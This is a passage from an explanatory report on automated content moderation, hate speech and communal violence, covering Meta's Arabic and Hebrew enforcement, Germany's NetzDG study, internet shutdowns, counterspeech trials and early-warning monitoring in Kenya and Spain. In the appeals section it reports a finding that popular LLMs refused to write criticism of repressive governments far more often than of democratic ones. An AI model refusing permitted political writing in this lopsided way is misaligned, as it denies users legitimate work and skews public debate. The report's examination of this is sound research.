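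The estimate also depends on who labels the sample. In 2025 several of Meta's prevalence figures rose largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers. Meta has since begun using AI to measure prevalence as well. If the software that removes hate speech and the software that measures it both miss a Tigrinya insult, the published figures will omit it. Independent annotators labeling random samples from each country could find it.

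### Arabic and Hebrew in Israel and Palestine

In May 2021 Israel and armed groups in Gaza fought for 11 days, after protests over the planned eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem and clashes at the al-Aqsa mosque. Many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, the consultancy that had assessed its role in Myanmar, and published it in September 2022.

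BSR concluded that Meta had over-enforced its rules on Arabic content, relative to the number of users, and under-enforced them on Hebrew content. Meta's software flagged potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It also did not reliably send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, so someone from Morocco might have had to judge a Palestinian's post.

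One mistake came from a person rather than a classifier. An employee of an outside contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms while copying from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. As a result, Instagram users could not use the hashtag to find posts about Al-Aqsa, one of Islam's holiest sites.

BSR found no evidence that Meta had intended to favour either side, but the effects were biased. The two kinds of error, removing harmless posts and missing harmful ones, hurt the same people. Suppose a platform has a hate speech classifier for Dovari but none for Kelsh. Dovari users lose some harmless posts to the classifier's mistakes, and they also see more threats because nobody is looking for hate in Kelsh. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that weak knowledge of a language and its context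 can cause both over-enforcement and under-enforcement.

More removals in Arabic would not be enough to prove bias. Meta bans support for Hamas, which the US government lists as a terrorist organisation, so applying its rules equally could still lead Meta to remove more posts in Arabic. BSR's conclusion is stronger evidence of bias because it also concerned posts that Meta had removed by mistake.

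Meta had built a Hebrew classifier by the time BSR's review came out. But after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was not using it on Instagram comments because the classifier had too little data to work properly. The newspaper also reported that Meta had lowered how certain its software had to be before hiding hostile comments, from the usual 80% to 40% in much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

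Meta lowered the threshold in response to a surge in hostile comments, but a lower threshold also hides more harmless comments, and here this affected Palestinians most. The difference came from a decision by people at Meta, and a more accurate classifier alone would not have removed it.

Human Rights Watch reported in December 2023 that it had examined 1,050 removals and other restrictions on Facebook and Instagram, and judged that 1,049 involved peaceful content in support of Palestine. It had asked users to send in examples, so the collection shows that wrongful removals were widespread but not how often Meta made the same mistake with posts supporting Israel.

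The new systems might narrow the gap, because an LLM does not need a separate classifier for each language. Meta's greater reliance on user reports could widen it if one side is better organised at reporting. To find out, researchers would need error rates for Arabic and Hebrew from the same period, under the same rules.

### Lost evidence of atrocities

A video of soldiers shooting prisoners may break a platform's rules on graphic violence and also be the best evidence of a war crime. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused over the killing of 33 people. The prosecution relied partly on videos of the killings that had circulated on social media.

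Software that searches for violence or extremist symbols will find videos of killings whether the person who posted them was celebrating the violence or documenting it. In 2017 YouTube introduced software to detect extremist material and took down many videos that Syrian activists had posted as a record of the war. Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 items of online content cited in its reports and found in 2020 that 619 (11%) were gone. It could not always tell whether the platform or the user had deleted them.

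Somebody had already found those items. When software removes a video within seconds, investigators may never learn that it existed, so they cannot ask the platform for a copy. The person who filmed it may have lost the phone or died.

After 7 October, Meta lowered its thresholds for automatically removing content, which led its software to remove an Instagram video showing the aftermath of a strike near al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, including injured and dead children. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal too. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Oversight Board took up the case.

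Hateful posts can also be evidence. The Myanmar army's hidden pages helped UN investigators document its campaign against the Rohingya, partly because Facebook had kept the data after taking the pages down. A platform can therefore remove incitement from public view and still preserve it for a court, but someone must decide what to keep, and for how long, before the platform deletes its copies. Keeping an archive also creates a risk, because a government could demand it to identify the people who filmed its soldiers.

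### Self-censorship and weak appeals

People who expect a platform to delete their posts may stop writing them. This is hard to measure because unwritten posts leave no record. The best evidence is people's own accounts of what they have changed, such as those of Ethiopian fact-checkers who now paraphrase hateful remarks instead of quoting them. Good told the royal commission that after 7 October, Jewish users had complained that Meta was removing posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism.

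People spreading hate also adapt. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to attack people, and told Meta to check that its training data includes hateful uses of emojis in every language. Users trying to avoid detection will keep looking for new codes, while someone quoting an insult to condemn it may give up.

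Leaving threats up can silence people too. According to Security Management, Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2019 that rules against harassment protect speech because they keep users from being frightened into silence. In a divided society, a platform that removes too much in one language and too little in another can silence a minority both by deleting its posts and by leaving up threats against it.

Appeals should correct some of the mistakes that automated moderation makes, but they work badly if the same software makes both decisions. A model that mistakes a condemnation of genocide for a call to commit it will probably do so again on appeal. Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but in describing its new systems it does not promise the same for every deleted post.

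Getting a person to review a case can depend on having contacts at the platform, which a fact-checker in Bahir Dar is unlikely to have. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, describes a woman journalist who had to use her contacts inside Meta to get someone to review an account that was abusing her. One of the employees who spoke to the *Guardian* said that even people with such contacts now find it very difficult to get help.

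A platform can receive few appeals and still make many mistakes. Appeals fell in early 2025 because Meta was removing less, but they could also fall because people no longer expect an answer. Heise reports that Meta's LLMs learned partly from past decisions on appeals. A community whose members rarely appeal would therefore supply fewer corrections for training the software.

Automated moderation may also be biased against criticism of repressive governments. The Oversight Board found in July 2026 that popular LLMs refused to write such criticism more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic governments, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board did not test whether models used for moderation are more likely to remove it. This is worth checking because in many divided societies the government is a party to the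 conflict.

### The reviewers in Nairobi

From 2019 to early 2023, the contractor Sama did much of Facebook's moderation for sub-Saharan Africa from an office in Nairobi. Reviewers watched footage of killings, rapes and abuse for hours a day, some of it from wars in their own countries. *Time* magazine reported in 2022 that some took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there, sued Meta and Sama in Kenya that year. He said the work had given him post-traumatic stress disorder and that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise his colleagues. When Sama stopped doing content moderation in 2023, more than 180 reviewers brought a second case over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead.

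A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi assessed 144 of the reviewers for the second case and diagnosed all of them with PTSD, the *Guardian* reported in December 2024. The PTSD was severe or extremely severe in about four-fifths of them. These reviewers had chosen to join a lawsuit and had recently lost their jobs, so the proportion among all reviewers is probably lower, but the number of serious injuries at a single office is still large.

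Automation could prevent many such injuries, because Meta wants software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material. It will not help people who are already ill, and those who lose their jobs may also lose access to counselling. The Nairobi office employed native speakers of languages such as Amharic, who could recognise a local threat. If Meta stops employing them, it will have fewer experts to check whether its software works well in those languages.

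### The case for automation

The strongest reason for automation is that many countries would otherwise have almost no moderation. Facebook once had only two reviewers for Burmese and two for Sinhala. Suppose users report 10,000 posts in a week of riots. Two people reading 100 posts an hour each, eight hours a day, would need more than six days to read them all. An LLM could classify them within minutes, and even one that made many mistakes could put the most dangerous posts at the top of the queue.

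Speed matters most for rumours such as the petrol post, because a correct decision can come too late. Meta says it can also increase the capacity of its new systems in any language as needed. Hiring and training more Tigrinya speakers would take weeks, and might be impossible in a war.

Software has already improved enforcement in some areas. Meta credits its use of LLMs for a fall in views of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. Nudity is easier to recognise than incitement, so this is limited evidence of how well LLMs can moderate hate speech. But human reviewers also misjudge incitement, and an LLM that read the comments might well have acted on the post that UN investigators reported four times in Myanmar.

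The Oversight Board's co-chairs, who are among Meta's more persistent critics, also see large potential benefits in automated moderation. Aswad and colleagues mention fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, less harm to human reviewers and better moderation in languages that companies have neglected. But they warn that the systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis.

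These benefits depend on how Meta uses the software. An LLM that could recognise the petrol post as dangerous would not help if Meta ran it only after someone complained. Meta could instead use it to search for incitement in countries at risk before anyone complains, and send what it finds to local reviewers without letting the software delete anything. The reviewers' decisions would also show how often its flags were correct in each language. Meta would have to pay for more human review in some of its least profitable markets while it is cutting back on contractors everywhere.

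## Does removing hate speech reduce violence?

Removing hate speech can probably prevent some attacks, but nearly all the evidence comes from one German law. After the law took effect, attacks on refugees fell more in places where many people used the far-right AfD's Facebook page. There is no good evidence that internet shutdowns reduce violence, and they cut people in danger off from warnings and help. Replying to hate, or advertising against it, slightly reduced hateful posting in several experiments, but none of them measured violence.

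### What Germany's NetzDG required

The Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, put pressure on platforms to enforce existing German law, including the ban on incitement to hatred, without making any new kind of speech illegal. Platforms with more than 2 million registered users in Germany had to provide a button for reporting illegal posts and remove obviously illegal ones within 24 hours of a report. They also had to publish a report on their decisions twice a year. The law took effect in October 2017, with fines from January 2018. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a platform risked the maximum fine of €50 million for systemic failure to delete illegal content.

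Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first examined Twitter, collecting 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the word *Flüchtling* (refugee). They used Perspective to give each tweet a toxicity score between 0 and 1. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41, and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.80.

News about refugees could change everyone's tweets at once, so the researchers compared how tweets changed among the users the law was likely to affect most and among other users. The extra fall in toxicity among AfD followers was about 5% of the average score. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) was 4%. Among the quarter of users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law, the extra fall was 19%.

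The smaller figure is more credible. The researchers chose the most toxic users by their earlier scores, and people chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average later, whether or not a law changes. The comparison based on who follows the AfD avoids this problem because it does not use past scores to group users.

Twitter supplied only tweets that were still online, so the 19% fall reflects deleted tweets, more careful wording and tweets that people never wrote. A more carefully worded tweet can still make the same demand. A 19% fall is roughly the difference between "refugee scum must be removed from Germany" and "these refugees should get out of Germany".

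### Did attacks on refugees fall?

To study the law's effect on violence, the researchers used the same record of attacks and measure of AfD page users as the earlier Facebook study. They counted 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019, most of them damage to refugee homes. After the law, attacks fell by an additional 1% for each standard deviation in AfD page users per resident.

That percentage is probably too low. The researchers analysed a transformed count of attacks. A change in this count can be read as a percentage only when the counts are large, but most municipalities had no attacks in a typical quarter. The transformed count averaged 0.12 before the law, so the estimated fall of 0.009 is about 7.5% of the average.

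The estimate depends on an assumption called parallel trends. Suppose attacks fell from 10 to 8 in towns with few page users and from 12 to 9 in towns with many. The estimated effect of the law would be one fewer attack, the extra fall in the second group. This is correct only if attacks would have changed by the same number in both groups without the law.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but several results support the assumption. Attacks followed similar trends in both kinds of municipality from early 2016 until the law took effect. Refugee arrivals had slowed more than a year before that. Places with more AfD voters, as opposed to page users, saw attacks rise relative to other places after the law, so a general calming of right-wing areas cannot explain the result.

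Germany held a federal election a week before the law took effect, and activity on the AfD page may have dropped once the campaign was over. Controlling for votes would not remove that effect. However, the end of the campaign does not convincingly explain the fall in attacks, because places with many page users had not seen an unusual rise in attacks during the campaign, and the fall lasted for two years.

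A separate estimate compared Germany with an average of 21 other countries, weighted to match Germany's hate crime rate before the law. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than this comparison predicted. Lithuania made up 55% of the average, which is an odd weighting for a comparison with Germany, but leaving it out did not change the result.

The law does not seem to have worked by changing attitudes to refugees. In a survey that questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018, social media users' attitudes did not improve more than non-users' did. Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that the law made it harder for attackers to coordinate, because the effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person. But they knew the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. Group attacks were also more common in that sample, so the effect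 on them may have been no larger in proportion to their number.

The researchers warn against treating their results as blanket support for moderation. They could not count lawful posts that platforms deleted to avoid a fine, and wrongful removals are a serious problem in countries at risk of conflict. Use of the affected platforms rose by about 8%, which suggests that stricter moderation did not drive most people away. But Germany fell from third to seventeenth in an expert ranking of freedom of expression between 2016 and 2020, though it is unclear whether the law was responsible.

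### When the state spreads the hate

Most of the German attackers were private individuals acting against the state's wishes. Some may have needed a website to find allies or encouragement. Myanmar's army had a chain of command, so deleting its posts in 2017 would not have stopped it from coordinating. Deleting them might have made civilians less willing to join in, but the German study found no change in attitudes to support this.

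The result probably applies better to riots by loosely organised crowds, such as those around Kandy in 2018. Even there, a 24-hour deadline would have achieved little because Facebook had only two Sinhala reviewers. A company might also leave a small, unprofitable market rather than risk large fines there.

The NetzDG also relied on a government that wanted platforms to remove attacks on a minority. In November 2021 Facebook removed a post in which Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, urged citizens to "bury" the TPLF, the Tigrayan party his forces were fighting. If his government had been able to fine Facebook for its moderation decisions, the company would have had a reason to leave the post up. In a country like this, pressure to remove official incitement has to come from elsewhere, such as foreign regulators, courts or the company itself.

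### Shutting down the internet

Some governments cut off internet access for everyone instead of removing particular posts. Myanmar had a record 95 internet shutdowns in 2025 and India had 65, according to a count cited by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026). *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report on shutdowns in 2025, links 125 of that year's shutdowns to conflicts in 14 countries.

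Indian officials argue that internet shutdowns stop rumours from causing violence, but they often order them for other reasons. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation identified 127 shutdowns in India outside Jammu and Kashmir from 2020 to 2022. State governments ordered 54 because of protests, 37 to prevent cheating in exams and only 18 in response to communal violence.

Internet shutdowns are easier to study than gradual changes to a platform because, as ThePrint points out, they happen at a known time and place. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that Indian shutdowns were associated with more collective violence, but much less strongly with peaceful protest. Rydzak's explanation is that peaceful protest depends more on communication. Organisers of a march have to agree on a route and keep people to it, while a crowd can burn a shop with little planning.

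This does not prove that shutdowns cause riots. If officials cut the internet in the ten tensest districts, those districts could have more riots than the rest of the country even if the shutdowns had halved the number of riots there. Politics also complicates the comparison. Miner (2025) found in *Strategic disruptions* that Indian shutdowns occurred mostly where the ruling party had less support, after violence by the opposition and before an escalation in military violence. Some of the violence that follows a shutdown may therefore come from the state.

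In the Indian study of Koo, the link between posts and attacks disappeared during internet outages, but this does not show that there were fewer attacks overall. People could have organised some attacks by phone or in person.

Shutting down social media or the internet does not always stop violence. In May 2019, three weeks after Islamist bombers killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka, crowds attacked Muslim homes and shops. The government blocked Facebook and WhatsApp, but rioters killed a Muslim man that evening. Ethiopia's government cut the internet nationwide on 30 June 2020, hours after gunmen killed the singer Hachalu Hundessa, and more than 150 people died in the unrest that followed. Nobody knows whether more would have died without the shutdown.

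The harms of an internet shutdown are clearer. If the authorities had cut the internet in the town of the Kelsh and the Dovari on Thursday, nobody could have shared the petrol post. But the rumour was already spreading, and Dovari families could not have gone online to learn which streets were safe or to ask for help. Journalists could not have published a correction online either.

A shutdown also hides what attackers do. Phone and internet connections to Tigray went down when the war began in November 2020. Later that month, Eritrean soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum, but Amnesty International did not publish its findings on the massacre until February 2021. Human Rights Watch reports that authorities in the Indian state of Manipur blocked the internet completely for weeks after ethnic clashes in May 2023. A video of a mob parading two women naked became public only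 in July. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer who campaigns for digital rights, told Time that people could have reacted sooner if they had seen the videos in May.

### Speech laws in Ethiopia and Sri Lanka

In February 2020, Ethiopia's parliament passed the Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation, which covers speech that deliberately promotes hatred, discrimination or attack because of ethnicity, religion, race, gender or disability. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or up to five if an attack results. The law also punishes false statements that are highly likely to cause violence or public disturbance, if the speaker knew or should reasonably have known they were false. Spreading hate speech or disinformation from a social media account with more than 5,000 followers can lead to up to three years in prison.

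The shopkeeper who wrote the petrol post has 9,000 followers. Under the UN's Rabat test, an honest but careless mistake is not criminal incitement. Under the Ethiopian law, a prosecutor would need to show only that the shopkeeper should have known better and that the post was highly likely to cause trouble. The same standard endangers journalists, who often have to report before they can confirm everything. One of the first people prosecutors charged was a journalist, Yayesew Shimelis, over a report unrelated to ethnic hatred, which said the government was preparing 200,000 graves for victims of COVID-19.

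Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act, passed in January 2024, focuses on false statements. Someone who makes a false statement that threatens public order or promotes hostility between groups can go to prison for up to five years. A commission appointed by the president, with the approval of a constitutional council, can order people and platforms to take statements down. Critics fear this lets officials decide what is true in disputes where the government is a party.

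Sri Lanka's experience with an older law supports the concern. The country's ICCPR Act of 2007 copies much of its wording on incitement from Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2019, police used it against people who had not called for violence. In May, days after the anti-Muslim riots, they arrested a Muslim woman because they mistook the ship's wheel on her dress for a Buddhist symbol. That year they also held the writer Shakthika Sathkumara for more than four months over a short story that had offended Buddhist monks.

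These cases fit the argument that speech laws favor the majority in a divided society, since it usually has more influence over the police. But the laws are sometimes used against the majority's extremists too. In January 2025 a Sri Lankan court sentenced the Buddhist monk Galagodaatte Gnanasara, a prominent anti-Muslim campaigner, to nine months in prison for insulting Islam. He had made the remarks in 2016, so the conviction came too late to calm tensions at the time.

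Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend clear, narrow moderation rules based on existing laws, to avoid new restrictions on speech. This is sensible advice for Germany, but in Sri Lanka it would mean relying on laws that the police have already misused. There seems to be no study of whether either country's laws have reduced violence.

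### Answering hate instead of removing it

Counterspeech answers a hateful post and leaves it up, so it carries less risk of censorship. In the best-known field experiment, Hangartner and colleagues (2021) studied 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. They randomly assigned each user to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. The replies appealed to empathy with the people the tweet attacked, warned the user about possible consequences, or used humour.

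Only empathy had a consistent effect. It increased the deletion of old xenophobic tweets by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new ones over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. If posting followed a normal distribution, that reduction would move the average user from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

A later experiment by Bär and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about which messages work. Among 2,664 users of X (formerly Twitter), a standard warning about consequences reduced hate, but replies that an LLM tailored to each post did not and may have made it worse. Together, the two results suggest that counterspeech can have a small effect, but it is still unclear which messages will work.

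Siegel and Badaan (2020) tested replies to sectarian abuse on Arabic-language Twitter, a setting closer to the conflicts described here. Messages that appealed to a shared Muslim identity and were endorsed by religious leaders reduced the abuse most consistently. This suggests that counterspeech depends partly on who backs it, though leaders whom both sides respect may be hard to find during a war. Counterspeech is also unlikely to influence an officer who posts hate as part of the job.

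### The 2022 Campbell review and later trials

Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research for the Campbell Collaboration in *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*. Their searches produced 41,177 references, but only two studies met their criteria. They rejected 291 others at a late stage because those studies tested how accurately software detects hate, not whether anything reduces it.

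One of the two studies was an experiment with 180 participants in a German online forum, and the other evaluated a social media campaign in Indonesia. Together they showed a small reduction in hateful posting that could easily be due to chance (g = −0.134, 95% confidence interval −0.321 to 0.054). The abstract misprints the upper limit as −0.054, which would make the result look statistically significant.

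Even this estimate may overstate the evidence. The Indonesian study asked people how they would respond to a dispute, and the reviewers counted the answer "use social media" as hateful behaviour, although someone who chose it might have meant posting a polite complaint.

The German experiment also tested removing hostile comments. Participants who saw a forum without them wrote comments that were less hostile (g = −0.328). Seeing replies to the hostile comments had a smaller effect (g = −0.109), although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Windisch and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to judge whether such interventions work.

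Their review covered studies up to the end of 2020, and much larger trials have followed. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. This makes it less likely that hiding posts will improve people's conduct, but offensive remarks between neighbours are very different from ethnic incitement.

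The largest trial in a divided society took place in Nigeria. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 X users who had engaged with hate against Nigerian ethnic groups at least twice. For 20 weeks, they used X's advertising system to target about half of these users with a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities promoted good relations. Only 46% of the targeted users received it. Hate posts fell by 2.5% among all targeted users and by an estimated 5.5% among those who received the video. About three-quarters of the reduction remained over the following four months.

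Hate may have fallen partly because users in the video group posted 4.6% less overall, so it did not clearly become a smaller share of what they wrote. The researchers identified hate with the NaijaHate classifier, which wrongly flags many harmless posts, so a drop in posting would also reduce the number of false alarms. The videos had no significant effect on the half of users who had previously posted the largest share of hate.

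Jahani and colleagues also followed 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. The larger the share of an account's audience assigned to the videos, the fewer people reposted its hateful posts. The researchers calculate an average reduction of about 53%, which would matter far more than the direct effect. But they got that figure by scaling up the estimated effect of a one-point increase in the share, so it is much less certain than the 2.5%.

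None of these trials measured violence. A trial that did would have to assign a very large number of whole towns to different treatments, because attacks are rare and researchers cannot trace a riot to the posts that one user did or didn't see.

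## Can monitoring hate speech give warning of violence?

Monitoring hate speech can show which groups people are angry with and which rumours they believe, but there is little evidence that it can predict when and where violence will break out. Around Kenya's 2013 election, monitors found many calls to kill or expel people, but the election was largely peaceful. In Spain, inflammatory posts helped researchers forecast the number of hate crimes, but the forecasts worked best for the country as a whole. Outbreaks of communal violence are so rare that most alarms would be false, so an alarm can justify a phone call to a local mediator but not an arrest.

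### Prediction without causation

Hate speech can be a sign of coming violence without causing it. In the earlier example of the Kelsh and the Dovari, a rumour may have caused both the hateful posts and the assaults, but someone who saw the posts increase on Monday could still have warned Dovari families before the assaults began. Deleting the posts might have done harm by removing that warning.

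Even if hate speech causes violence, it can be a poor warning of it. Suppose that one in every 10,000 threatening posts leads to an attack. A monitor who reads that post may be unable to tell it from the other 9,999.

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act, identifies a place small enough to act in, and adds to what people already know. Kenyans know when the next election is, so they would learn nothing new from a system that gave a warning before every election and at no other time.

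### Umati and Kenya's 2013 election

More than 1,000 people died in ethnic violence after Kenya's presidential election in December 2007. Before the next presidential election in March 2013, the Nairobi technology centre iHub and the crowdsourcing organisation Ushahidi set up Umati (Swahili for "crowd") to record dangerous speech online.

iHub's *Umati* (2013) describes a team of five monitors. Four represented Kenya's largest ethnic groups, and the fifth covered Kiswahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes Kiswahili and English. A sixth, from the Somali community, joined in February 2013. Between them they read English, Kiswahili, Sheng, Kikuyu, Luhya, Kalenjin, Luo and Somali. For eight hours a day, they searched Facebook, Twitter, blogs, forums and newspaper comments for statements that attacked a group and contained either a hallmark of dangerous speech or a call to harm the group.

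The monitors scored each statement from 1 to 3 for how inflammatory it was, and scored the speaker's influence in the same way. iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) gives the formula that turned the two scores into a grade:

| How inflammatory | Little influence | Some influence | A lot of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
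| 3 | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

Any call to beat, kill or forcefully evict people scored 3, as did any claim that another group seriously threatened the audience, so the petrol post would have counted as extremely dangerous. The system was less exact than it appears in the table. A diagram in the same document swaps the two scores, which would make a call to kill only moderately dangerous if the speaker had little influence. The team also found that monitors had graded several calls for eviction as merely offensive, and had to go through the data again.

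Umati forwarded extremely dangerous statements and calls for help to Uchaguzi, a system that let Kenyans report election problems by text message. Uchaguzi passed information to organisations that could act on it, including the police. Umati called itself "not a legal or policing body" and did not try to have anyone prosecuted.

Susan Benesch, who advised the project, reports in *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections* (Benesch, 2014) that the monitors collected 5,683 examples in eight months, and that 25% contained a call to beat, kill or forcefully evict people. The 2015 document gives a total of over 7,000 examples but a similar share with such calls. More than 83% of the examples came from Facebook and fewer than 5% from Twitter, so a project that monitored only Twitter would have missed nearly all of them.

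### What a peaceful vote showed

The number of extremely dangerous statements rose from 197 in February 2013 to 321 in March, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections*. But Kenyans voted on 4 March, so many of the March statements were probably made afterwards, while people waited for the result or argued about it, which was too late to warn of violence on election day.

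The evidence for the months before conflicts. iHub reported that extremely dangerous speech probably fell between November and January, while Benesch writes that in January the monitors found inflammatory speech increasing in both amount and virulence. The same project's findings could therefore have supported opposite conclusions in January about whether the danger was growing.

iHub concluded that online hate speech cannot be relied on alone as a precursor to violence. Its researchers thought it was more useful as a glimpse of what Kenyans were saying to each other offline. They had also observed that most dangerous speech was a response to events, such as grenade attacks and opinion polls, which makes it less useful as an early sign.

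The warnings may have been right even though the vote was peaceful, because people may have prevented the violence. Journalists played down alarming stories, and musicians, churches and companies campaigned for peace. The International Criminal Court's prosecution of politicians over the earlier violence may also have deterred others. Benesch considers it impossible to measure how much each effort contributed. Even if it were possible, a single election could not show whether monitoring hate speech gives warning of violence.

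In September 2012 a member of parliament told a rally in Kayole that all Maasai must leave the area, and three Maasai were killed in clashes afterwards. The night before the vote, separatists killed at least 13 people on the coast. The Kayole speech was made in person, and an armed group has little reason to announce an attack in Facebook comments.

By 2015 the Umati team had automated some of the searching. It still needed people to recognise the hallmarks and judge the context.

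### Lexicons and Hatebase

Monitors from outside a country need to know which words to look for. PeaceTech Lab, an American non-profit, has compiled lexicons of inflammatory terms to help them. By 2021 it had worked with local partners in 13 countries, according to *A Lexicon of Hateful and Inflammatory Speech in the Central African Republic* (PeaceTech Lab, 2021).

For *Social Media and Conflict in South Sudan*, PeaceTech Lab invited more than 300 South Sudanese at home and abroad to take a survey in 2016 and received over 80 responses. It also held discussion groups and asked South Sudanese advisers to check the draft. Each main entry explains what a term means, why it is inflammatory, and what people could say instead.

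One entry is "MTN", the name of a mobile phone company whose slogan was "everywhere you go". Some South Sudanese used it as code for Dinkas, whom they accused of spreading into other groups' land. People reportedly stopped vehicles on the road from Juba to Yei and asked whether any "MTN" were inside. "No service available" could mean a Dinka who was unarmed and so safe to attack.

A search for "MTN" would also return complaints about phone coverage, so someone who knows the term's coded meaning still has to read the results. In late 2015 only about 1% of South Sudanese used Facebook, so many of the posts would have come from people living abroad.

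Lexicons also go out of date. PeaceTech Lab's *Hateful Speech and Conflict in the Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2021) calls itself a "snapshot" of how contributors understood the terms between March and September 2020. War broke out in Tigray two months later and may have changed what some of the terms meant.

Hatebase tried to do this on a much larger scale. It began in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that works to prevent mass atrocities, and described hate speech as a "potential early warning indicator of violence". Hatebase's *The Platform* advertises data in more than 95 languages and 175 countries. Other organisations could connect this data to their own software. In 2022 its owners retired the service to work on other projects. Hatebase deleted its user data and left the website online as an archive, so organisations could no longer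 get new data from it.

A lexicon helps people find and understand posts. It does not show how many such posts there have to be before violence becomes likely.

### Forecasting hate crime in Spain

Arcila Calderón and colleagues (2024), in *From online hate speech to offline hate crime*, tested whether posts on Facebook and X could predict the number of hate crimes against migrants and LGBT people in Spain. They compared the posts with internal police records from 2016 to 2018, measuring hatred, toxicity (roughly, how abusive the language was) and sentiment (how positive or negative it was) in the posts.

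The researchers ran 48 models using three methods. Vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each series of numbers from its own past values and those of the others. GLMNet is a form of regression that gives less weight to predictors that help little. XGBTree combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The models made daily and weekly forecasts for four time periods.

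The best model for crimes against migrants had an R² of 64%, and the best for crimes against LGBT people had 53%. R² is the share of the variation in the number of crimes that a model accounts for, so a forecast that always gave the average would score 0% and a perfect one would score 100%. If the weekly number of crimes typically differed from the average by five, a model with an R² of 64% would typically be off by three.

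Toxicity predicted crime better than hatred or sentiment did, and Facebook posts predicted it better than tweets. In most cases the speech came before the crime. The researchers do not claim that the speech caused the crime, but they suggest that inflammatory language could be a leading indicator and help prevent attacks.

These results are promising, but the best of 48 models may have scored well partly by luck. R² also does not show how much the posts improved the predictions, because past crime figures might have predicted much of the same variation. A stricter test would compare each model with one based only on past crimes and the calendar, using later data that was not used to fit either one.

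The best models also predicted weekly totals better than daily ones, and totals for Spain as a whole better than those for Madrid. Larger totals are usually easier to predict because chance matters less. But the police can't use a weekly national forecast to decide which streets to watch.

Other research has similar limits. Cardiff University's *Increase in online hate speech leads to more crimes against minorities* (2019) suggests that an algorithm based on the London study of hateful tweets could help police predict spikes in crime. But the London study matched tweets and crimes from the same month, so it did not test whether the tweets gave advance warning. In the 2025 study of Koo, the popularity of a Hindu slogan predicted attacks in India a day later. However, its measured popularity was the same in every state, so it could not show where an attack was likely.

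### Measuring peaceful speech

Some researchers look for signs of peace instead. In *AI application gives users real-time feedback on the level of peace*, Gilda, Dungarwal and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on about 700,000 news articles from 18 countries. They labelled each article "high-peace" or "low-peace" according to how peaceful its country was. The networks classified about 97% of the test articles correctly, but only 70% to 73% of those in a separate news collection, and they failed on transcripts of YouTube videos.

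The researchers attribute the failure to differences between written and spoken language. The networks may also have learned to recognise countries. The test articles came from the same 18 countries as the training articles, so a network could give the right answer from the name of a city or politician, without detecting anything peaceful in the text.

The team used LLMs to score the videos on five qualities that earlier research had linked with peace, such as compassion rather than contempt and nuance rather than simplification. Three people scored 52 videos for comparison. The LLMs' scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in the human scores, compared with 3% for software that measured emotion word by word. In that software's scores, contempt for immigrants and praise for a policy could cancel each other out.

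The LLM scores are for a browser extension that shows viewers the tone of what they watch. The team did not test whether tone changes before violence. The country labels would not help test this because they do not show which week or town became more dangerous.

### Why most alarms would be false

After a massacre, investigators can often trace a path back through earlier threats, but using threats to predict one is much harder. Timothy Quinn, who founded Hatebase, wrote that "the haystack tells us little of the needle" in *Monitoring hate speech as a law enforcement tool* (2019).

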